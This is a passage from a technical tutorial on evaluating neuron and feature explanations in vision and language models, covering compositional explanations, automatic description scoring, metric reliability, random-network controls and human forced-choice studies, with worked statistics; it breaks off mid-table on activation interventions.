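One word can't describe a neuron that responds to both dogs and airplanes. Compositional explanations, a 2020 extension of Network Dissection, describe neurons with formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The method combines the labelled areas with AND, OR and AND NOT, and searches for the formula with the highest IoU.

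Trying every formula would take too long, since 1,000 concepts and three connectives give about 9 billion chains of three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin use a beam search, which keeps the five best formulas at each length and extends each one with every connective and concept. This gives 15,000 candidates per step, but the search can miss a good formula if its first part scores poorly. They also replace human labels with a segmentation model that can mark any concept the user names, and they split each neuron's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each.

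For 512 neurons in a scene classifier, the average IoU with the model's labels was 0.21 in the lowest activation range and 0.08 in the highest. With human labels it was 0.22 and 0.07, so automatic labelling made little difference. Larger regions overlap more by chance. If a range and an unrelated concept each cover 40 percent of all pixels, their expected IoU is 0.25, compared with 0.01 if each covers 2 percent. The higher scores in the lowest range therefore don't show that the weakest activations are the easiest to describe. La Rosa and Gilpin also regard many formulas for that range as uninformative defaults.

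In the highest range, formulas from human and automatic labels shared only 56 percent of their concepts. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Others arise because the right concept isn't on the list. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows but was described as "trade name, brand name" until the researchers added the missing concepts, which raised the IoU. Longer formulas are also riskier, because allowing another concept can never lower the best IoU on the images used for the search. They therefore have to be scored on new images.

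### A language model that reads the examples

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI started the current approach for language models in 2023, with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One model receives excerpts of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a sentence about what the excerpts have in common. Another model uses that sentence to predict the activations on other excerpts.

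In *NeuronScope*, the prompt for the description writer encloses the activating tokens in markers and includes a reminder that an activation can depend only on the words up to that token, since a language model reads from left to right. Without this reminder, the writer might propose a description like "adjectives before the word 'economy'", which is impossible because "economy" comes after the adjective.

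Free-form descriptions can express things that word lists can't, but they tend to be too broad. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE unit that fired on the token "tasks" in all three of its top examples. The automatic description was about nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", often in a professional context. That fits the examples, but it also predicts activations on "duty" and "assignment", for which the examples give no evidence. Later methods therefore often generate several candidate descriptions and keep the one that best predicts the unit's activations, so the choice of score is very important.

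### Predicting activations on new inputs

Scoring needs someone or something to apply the description. For images, this can be a set of existing labels, a model that estimates whether a concept is present, or human raters. For text, a language model usually does it, in one of three ways:

- In simulation, the model predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
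- In detection, the model picks out the excerpts in which the neuron fires.
- In fuzzing, the excerpts come with some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the neuron.

Simulation is the most informative and the most expensive. All three need new inputs.

Suppose the test set has 100,000 tokens, and a labeller marks where the concept is present:

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent | Total |
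|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Concept absent | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The common measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of activations on which the concept is present: 800/1,000, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires: 800/2,000, or 0.40.
- IoU is 800/(1,000 + 2,000 − 800), or 0.36.
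- The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 800/(1,000 + 2,000), or 0.53.
- Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the description is right: (800 + 97,800)/100,000, or 98.6 percent.

The high accuracy is weak evidence for the description. The neuron fires on so few tokens that accuracy hardly depends on them, and the description "it never fires" would score 99.0 percent. The recall of 0.80 is also high, but the precision shows that the neuron doesn't fire on most occurrences of the concept, so the description is too broad or leaves out some condition.

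*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so it uses "precision" and "recall" as above. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. It is safest to write out each measure in full, such as "the share of inputs matching the description that activate the neuron".

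Correlation doesn't require a threshold for "active". If aᵢ is the neuron's activation on input i, cᵢ the predicted activation, and μ and σ their means and standard deviations, it is

r = average of (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c).

With only zeros and ones, as in the table, r is 0.56. With real activations, r is also higher when the description predicts which inputs activate the neuron strongly. Like standardised activation, r doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron.

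These scores all depend on the labeller as well as the description. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 tokens that have the concept. A labeller who finds all of them but wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 99,000 tokens adds 990 false labels, which cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.50. For rare concepts, it is worth checking a sample of the labels by hand before rejecting a description.

### Which measures notice a bad description

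Most wrong descriptions are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on dogs and cats. "Animal" has perfect recall because the neuron fires only on animals, and "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog. Of the descriptions they compare, only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

They turned this into two tests. Starting from correct labels for a neuron's concept, the missing-labels test deletes half of them at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. This is what happens to a perfect description of a neuron that fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens:

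| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on simulated neurons and on real units from vision and language models. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of the units in every version of the tests. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. On real units, recall detected the extra labels in 0 percent of cases, and precision detected the missing labels in 46 percent. Accuracy detected missing labels in only 24 percent, mainly because some neurons rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, losing half of the labels lowers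 accuracy by 0.0005, which is less than the 0.001 needed to pass.

Real descriptions are wrong in more systematic ways than random labels, but the results were almost the same when the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

A good measure can still fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. Bills and colleagues calculated correlation on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, which takes less compute than scoring a large random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. Correlation then detected the extra labels for only 60 percent of units, down from over 99 percent. Only the random inputs can reveal that a description is too broad, and 25 are too few. If the extra labels fall on 1 percent of inputs, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the 25 has one. A larger random sample fixes this,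 and so does weighting each part of the sample by how common such inputs are.

The second experiment used neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. The researchers scored every neuron with every candidate description and checked whether the correct pairs came out on top, where 1 is a perfect result:

| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
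| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 |

Rank correlation does badly because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron much. Cosine similarity does well, but it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which is a problem for neurons that are always somewhat active. Correlation on a large random sample is the best default, with precision and recall reported next to it to show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. Output neurons are easier to describe than hidden ones, though, so these results are a better guide to how the measures rank than to the scores to expect.

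### How far the score depends on the dataset

Even a good measure gives only an estimate, and a method that chooses among thousands of concepts will sometimes pick one that fits well by luck. Yan and colleagues point out that this is machine learning in reverse, because you search for a concept that matches a fixed neuron instead of a network that matches fixed labels. The standard mathematics for overfitting therefore applies.

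Let n be the number of test inputs, |C| the number of candidate concepts and δ the accepted risk of error. For accuracy, all the measured scores are within

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. If the highest measured score is too high by r and the truly best concept's is too low by r, the difference between them can be no larger than 2r.

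For IoU, only the inputs where the concept is present or the neuron is active count towards n. The example with 100,000 tokens had 2,200 such inputs. With a list of 1,198 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is 0.05, so the measured IoU of 0.36 is fairly reliable. With a tenth of the data, n would be 220 and r would be 0.16. The method could then choose a concept whose IoU is 0.31 below that of the best one. Lengthening the list has a much smaller effect, as going from 1,198 concepts to 20,000 raises r by only 12 percent.

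Simulations confirmed that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. Accuracy had the smallest error in every setting, but that isn't a reason to use it, because it barely changes when the description is bad.

The guarantee assumes independent inputs. Photographs may be close to independent, but neighbouring tokens in a document aren't, so the effective n for text is smaller than the token count. More importantly, the guarantee covers only new inputs of the same kind. Yan and colleagues mention that a neuron in a chest X-ray model might seem to represent lung opacity but actually respond to markings used by one hospital. If the opacity and the markings always occur together in the data, more of the same X-rays won't reveal the mistake.

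They also measured how stable the chosen concept is. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking images at random with replacement, and chose a concept from each. This table gives the average share of draws that produced a neuron's most common concept:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

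For CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16, half of the draws gave a concept other than the most common one, and it took about six concepts to cover 90 percent of the draws. Publishing such a set is more honest than publishing a single label. The 100 repetitions added only about 30 percent to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the activations are calculated only once.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that such a set contains the right concept. They reason that if the right concept were missing from a set covering 95 of 100 draws, all 95 would have had to miss it. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. It also treats the draws as independent attempts, which is doubtful when they all reuse the same images, because a bias in those images affects every draw. Testing on a second source is a better check than resampling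 the first. For the BERT neuron whose pattern changed from one dataset to the next, resampling any one dataset could have given a perfectly stable answer.

### High scores from untrained networks

A description can pass all of these tests and still reveal nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues showed this by applying the same procedure to language models with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

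- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with all of its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise as the embedding of each token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 units and scored them by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

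In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network. Only the random network with noise embeddings scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. The scores therefore seem to separate trained from random networks less well as models get larger, at least in this family.

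A random network can produce units that are easy to describe because it still receives real text. The word "papers" has the same embedding each time it appears, and the random weights turn that embedding into a similar pattern. An SAE can find that pattern, and "the word 'papers'" is an accurate description of it. The noise embeddings remove this regularity, which explains why their scores are so low.

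To compare the networks, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Some units in the trained model had both a wide spread and a high score. These units are the best evidence of learned features, because a description that predicts activation across many different words must capture something beyond a word's form.

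A high score therefore shows that a description predicts a unit's activations, but not that training created the feature or that the network uses it. The experiment was on SAE units, which are trained to find sparse patterns, so ordinary neurons in a random network could score quite differently. The control is easy to repeat for neurons by randomising the weights, running the same procedure and reporting both scores. Repeating it with correlation on a large random sample would also be useful, since AUROC was among the measures that failed the extra-labels test.

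### Testing hypotheses before accepting them

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test that can reject a description before anyone relies on it. They first discard neurons without a clear preference by dividing the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations by the median and requiring a ratio above 10. This excludes always-active units, such as neuron A from the ranking example. For each remaining neuron, they

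1. take the 20 images that activate it most and crop each to the area with the highest activation,
2. group similar crops, so that different features end up in different groups,
3. use CLIP to find the two best concepts for each group,
4. generate new images of each concept with a text-to-image model,
5. measure the activation rate, the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the original images do.

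For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the images that activated it most suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". To go beyond observation, the test created images of each concept and checked whether the neuron responded. The activation rates were 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards, so the beards were probably a coincidence of the selected photographs.

On ResNet-50, the method reached an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 45 percent for Network Dissection. Much of this lead comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the average. They discard every hypothesis whose activation rate is below the mean and report the mean of the rest. If four hypotheses have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6. Discarding the last two raises it to 0.85, although no description has improved. Without this step, the method's average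 is 73 percent, still well above CLIP-Dissect's. However, the method also leaves out the neurons that are hardest to describe.

On output neurons, where the correct answer is known, the descriptions were about as similar to the true class names as those from CLIP-Dissect (0.791 against 0.787 on one measure). The advantage is therefore mainly in rejecting bad descriptions rather than writing better ones. That is useful if the results include the number of rejected hypotheses.

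The activation rate also can't show that a description is too narrow, because it is the precision from the worked example, measured on generated images. For example, a neuron that responds to all fur would have a high activation rate for "curly dense coat". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this limits any score based only on generated images, because such images can't show what else activates the neuron. Checking the description against ordinary photographs that activate the neuron would show whether it is too narrow.

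The generator must also be able to produce images of the concept. On a network trained on satellite photographs, which look quite different from the generated images, the average rate fell to 75 percent and CLIP-Dissect's fell to 43 percent.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Even a careful writer can end up describing a polysemantic neuron with one vague sentence that covers everything. *NeuronScope* splits the task between several language-model calls. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the top excerpts and then breaks them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol '#' in a code comment". A clustering step groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group.

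The last stage refines each description separately. GPT-4o sees the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, up to five times. A smaller model predicts the activations from each version, and the version with the highest correlation wins. These are the results for an early layer in three models, with 200 neurons each:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Correlation before refinement | Correlation after refinement |
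|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.29 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Refinement raised the average score in all twelve layers tested, usually by 0.05 to 0.10. Part of this gain may be luck, because the same kind of score both selects the best description and measures the result. If 40 candidates were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.03, the best would still score about 0.065 above the average. Scoring the final descriptions once on text not used in the refinement would show how much of the gain is real.

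*NeuronScope* also compares scores only between two versions of its own method. It gives examples next to those of an earlier method that writes one description per neuron, but it reports no scores for that method, so its results don't show that several descriptions predict better than one. The 200 neurons were those that fired most often in each layer, and these may be the ones without a specific feature.

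A neuron's descriptions can overlap, so their number isn't a count of unrelated features. One Llama neuron got three descriptions, each broader than the last: the token "Rolla", which is a town in Missouri; towns known for a particular institution; and any town or city in the world. The earlier method's single description, names of certain American cities in contexts such as universities, seems at least as helpful as these three.

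A better test would score the descriptions together by predicting that the neuron fires whenever any of them applies. In the worked example, the first description missed 200 of the 1,000 activations. Suppose a second description covers all 200 and doesn't overlap with the first. If its concept occurs on 300 tokens, the IoU rises from 0.36 to 0.43, so the second description is worth adding. If it occurs on 5,000 tokens, the IoU falls to 0.14, even though the two descriptions together cover every activation.

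## Testing whether people understand the feature

A high automatic score shows that a model can use a description to predict a neuron's activations, but the people the description is usually meant for may not be able to. For example, a scoring model may recognise a rare dog breed that most readers can't, so a description naming that breed could score well but be of little use to them. Conversely, someone who has looked at a neuron's top images may predict its activations quite well without being able to say why.

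"Interpretable" can mean several things. A person might be able to predict which of two new photographs activates neuron 4 more, point to the part of a photograph that activates it, or say that it detects snow. Each ability needs its own test because a person can have one without the others. For example, someone might reliably point to a certain kind of curved edge but have no word for it.

### The forced-choice test

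Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can predict the activations of channels in Inception V1. They used each channel's mean activation before the ReLU. In one trial, a participant

1. sees nine reference images with very high activation on one side of the screen and nine with very low activation on the other,
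2. sees two new photographs in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range,
3. picks the photograph that should activate the channel strongly and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3,
4. finds out which photograph was correct.

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images made by activation maximisation in others, but the two new images were always photographs.

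In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92 percent of the time with photographs as references and 82 percent with synthetic images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references they were right close to 50 percent of the time, so the two new photographs alone were not enough to work out the answer.

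A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, varied the number of references:

| References | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One image with high activation | 73% | 65% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activation | 91% | 72% |

Experts did not do significantly better than other participants, which suggests that researchers can recruit ordinary crowd workers for this test. Photographs may have had an advantage as references because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs as references, but synthetic images may still be informative about other inputs.

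Participants' ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images seemed varied widely, so asking people whether they understand a channel is a poor replacement for testing them. Some participants also said that if they could tell one photograph belonged with the low-activation images, they picked the other one, a strategy that turned out to be important.

### Nine models, 30 people per unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same test to compare nine image models. They chose 84 units at random from each model and had 30 crowd workers judge each unit, which took 63 people per model completing 40 trials each. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

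With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), the oldest design in the comparison. The newer ConvNeXt and ViT models did slightly worse. Larger models and training sets therefore brought no visible improvement. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between two models, so it could have missed a small benefit of scale.

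Thirty people per unit is enough to compare models but gives only a rough estimate for a single unit. If the true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because a unit's 30 answers come from only ten sets of images, each judged by three people, so an unusually easy set affects three answers at once.

The 80 percent also applies only to the easiest version of the test, in which the new photographs come from the extreme ends of the activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme photographs and the same references. Even when the activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. People often did badly in the harder versions on units they had understood well in the easy one. Someone can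 know what a unit's top images have in common and still have a poor idea of how it responds to other images, as with the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied.

### An automatic substitute for the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about 25,000 dollars, according to an estimate in the 2023 study. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

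The program uses DreamSim, a model of image similarity that its developers adjusted to match human judgments. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the references with high and low activation, and q⁺ and q⁻ the new photographs with high and low activation. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

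where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how quickly the probability changes, and the researchers fitted it using 5 percent of the units with human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The scores correlate closely with human accuracy, at 0.98 for whole-model averages and 0.80 for single units. Random variation in 30 human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 for single units, so the scores could improve little on these data.

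Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions made in advance. In each of two models, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 people on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85. Choosing extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get, but the result still supports using the program to decide which units to show to people.

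The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, when one ResNet-50 was trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

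The untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour and images with similar colours are easy to match. The random language models also scored above chance in the tests of automatic descriptions.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, including how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether the examples show several themes. In user studies, these measures often did better than the participants. That makes them useful for sorting units, but a measure that outperforms people can't show whether people understand a unit.

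The program can also find the right answer by elimination. If the two new photographs are equally similar to the high-activation references, those terms cancel and leave s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2, so the program still favours the right answer. If people also answer by elimination, the program's close agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems.

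### Correct answers without seeing the feature

If the low-activation references show corn and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can pick the other photograph by elimination, without knowing what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps.

In their control, they replaced the high-activation references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around position 25,000 out of 50,000. They left the low-activation references in place. If the test measured only whether people understood what activates the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent. These are the results for two of the nine models from the 2023 study:

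| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Trials in the control | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Difference between original and control | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy in the original test, but ViT-B/32 had the larger gain over its control. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw accuracy can't be compared between models because their baselines differ. The evidence for this is good, since the two baselines differ by 6.4 points and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

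The reversed order is less certain. Assuming every answer is independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.4-point difference between the gains runs from about −0.3 to 7.1, which includes zero. The reversal also depends on subtracting the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points over its baseline, or 57.5 percent, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, or 56.9 percent. The models are practically equal on this measure, so the data don't show which one is easier to interpret.

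The other seven models have no such control, and their baselines could change the ranking too. The finding that scale doesn't help may still be right, but the small differences between models in the 2023 study are hard to interpret.

Elimination could count as a form of understanding. If corn suppresses a neuron, someone who recognises this knows something true about the neuron, and a good description might mention it. But they can know this without knowing what activates the neuron, so the control is the right baseline for a claim about the activating feature. The original 50 percent is still reasonable if the claim is only that people can predict by any means, including elimination.

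### The baseline for one neuron

The baseline matters even more when you test a single neuron. Suppose 22 of 30 people choose correctly, which is 73 percent. If their answers are independent and each has probability b of being right without any understanding of the activating feature, the probability of at least 22 correct answers is

P(X ≥ 22) = Σₖ₌₂₂³⁰ (30 choose k) bᵏ(1 − b)³⁰⁻ᵏ.

This table gives the result for three baselines, along with the number of correct answers needed to bring the probability below 0.05:

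| Baseline | Probability of 22 or more correct | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.008 | 20 |
| 53.6% | 0.022 | 22 |
| 60% | 0.094 | 23 |

With a baseline of 50 percent, 22 correct answers would be strong evidence that people understand the neuron. But if people can get 60 percent right by elimination alone, they would get 22 or more right about one time in eleven without understanding it.

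The 60 percent baseline is an average over ResNet-50's units. The baseline could be far above 60 percent for a neuron whose low-activation images all show corn, and close to 50 percent for one whose low-activation images have no obvious theme. A claim about one neuron therefore needs a control on that neuron.

### Clicking on the feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tests that participants can't pass by ruling out a wrong photograph. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature is active. In one test they then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature, and in the other they describe the feature in their own words.

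These tests used SAE features instead of neurons because many neurons are polysemantic. The results therefore don't show how well people would do if tested on neurons from the same models, although the procedure would work for neurons too.

To score a click, the researchers compare it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

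s = p/(2m) if p is below m, and s = 1 − (1 − p)/(2(1 − m)) otherwise.

A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest pixel scores 1. Suppose 70 percent of the pixels are below the average because the feature is active in a small area. A click with p = 0.85 then scores 0.75, and one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25.

Random clicks don't always average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. The mean score is 0.25 for clicks where the heatmap is below its average and 0.75 for clicks where it is above. If m is the share of the image below the average, completely random clicks therefore average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.40 in the example. People also tend to click on the main object in a photograph rather than at random, so scoring the same clicks against another feature's heatmap of that photograph would give a better baseline.

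The written descriptions get two scores. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops of the activating photographs. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions are, measured with a language model that compares sentences. Agreement alone isn't enough, because everyone could make the same mistake. For example, if a feature responds to the bulging eyes of stingrays, all participants might write "stingray".

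Participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. High confidence with low plausibility suggests that a feature is misleading, and low confidence with low agreement suggests that it is unclear.

### Results for six vision transformers

The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Two models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The others are foundation models, which researchers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. These are the median scores, except that confidence is an average:

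| Model | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B in both tests, though they are about the same size. The plausibility values look low because CLIP similarities are modest even for matching images and texts. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature's images scored 0.19.

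The size of the gap in the click test depends on how the researchers calculate the heatmaps. With a second method, the same clicks gave ViT-B 73.8 and DINOv3 72.4, which reduced the gap from 6.4 points to 1.4. The written descriptions gave a more consistent result. Both models trained on labels scored higher than all four foundation models with each of the seven image-text models used for scoring.

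Features that were active in small areas were easier to locate. Across models, this property had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score. This is plausible because a small active area gives people an obvious place to click, but there were only six models. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units with the forced-choice task and found no reliable relationship.

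Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. This conclusion is too strong for the data, because with six models only correlations beyond about ±0.81 are significant. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation (labelling each pixel) were between −0.48 and −0.77. These agree in direction with the automatic results for 835 models, so more accurate models may well be somewhat harder to interpret. For a third task, grouping the parts of each object, the correlations were close to zero.

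Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature, correlating at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and agreement. A convincing set of images can therefore give people a clear but wrong idea of the feature.

### Human tests for language models

The blinded ratings of SoLU neurons and BERT sentences are weaker evidence because they show only whether readers saw a pattern. Neither group of readers had to predict activations on new text. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues still listed extending their automatic measure to language models as future work.

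The forced choice is easy to adapt to text. A reader studies the description or some marked excerpts, then sees two new excerpts with one marked word in each and picks the word they think activates the neuron more. For a model that processes text from left to right, the excerpts should end at the marked word.

The silent excerpt determines what such a test measures. Suppose the description is "snow as weather". If the activating excerpt is about a blizzard and the silent one is about tax law, readers can choose correctly from the topic alone. A better pair would be "The road was closed by snow" and "The clinic was founded by Dr Snow". Both contain the word "snow", but only the first uses it to mean weather, so readers have to apply the whole description.

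People could also rate single words, as language models do in automatic scoring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a scale from 0, for a token unrelated to the description, to 9, for the strongest possible example. The correlation between people's ratings and the neuron's activations would show whether people can use the description across the whole activation range.

A useful control is to give some readers the description of a different neuron. If they do almost as well as readers with the right description, their answers come from clues in the excerpts. For instance, a neuron may usually fire on the most unusual word in a sentence, and readers may choose that word whichever description they are given.

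### A minimal protocol

For one neuron, the following design is affordable and includes a baseline. The sample sizes are for the forced choice.

| Step | What to do |
|---|---|
| Claim | Decide in advance whether people should predict, point to or name the feature. |
| Test inputs | Prepare at least ten sets, without any inputs used to write the description. Test extreme and moderate activations separately. |
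| Control | For images, replace the high-activation references with mid-ranked ones. For descriptions, use one from another neuron. |
| Sample | Recruit 50 people for the real test and 50 others for the control, with one answer per person for each level of activation. |
| Checks | Include practice trials and several trials with an obvious answer. |
| Report | Give both accuracies, their difference with a confidence interval, and the number of people excluded under each rule. |

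If the true accuracies are 85 percent in the real test and 60 percent in the control, groups of 50 have about an 80 percent chance of producing a significant difference. With groups of 30, the chance is about 59 percent. Each person can judge many neurons in one session, so testing 40 neurons doesn't require 40 times as many people. The results need a correction for multiple tests, since about two of 40 neurons would otherwise pass by chance at the 0.05 level.

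A study of a whole model should spread participants' answers over more units. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that a random 60 gave nearly the same average as all 80. Reducing the number of units did less harm than reducing the images and trials per unit.

Exclusion rules need to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because they can remove a large part of the data. In the 2023 study, about 43 percent of all responses failed at least one rule. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded people who

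- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- answered fewer than four of the five obvious trials correctly,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500 seconds,
- chose the same position on the screen in more than 90 percent of trials,
- had already taken part.

The time limits suit a session of about 55 trials and would need adjusting for a shorter or longer one. Reporting the accuracy with and without the exclusions shows how much the result depends on them.

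## Testing what the neuron does by changing it

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the rest of the network hardly uses the neuron. Suppose the four-neuron layer belongs to a network that only decides whether a photograph shows a car, and its car score is 2a₁ + 0.01a₄. On the ski slope, neuron 4 wins with an activation of 4.4, and "snow" describes it correctly, but it adds only 0.044 to the score. Neuron 1, which never wins, adds 3.0 to the score on the red car. This difference can't be seen in the activations because it depends on the weights after the layer. In a deep network, many more layers follow, so researchers usually change the activation and measure how the output changes.

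### Four ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on some input, an average of 3 over the dataset and an activation of 1 on a contrasting input. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the output, the four common interventions give these results:

| Intervention | New activation | Change in the output | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
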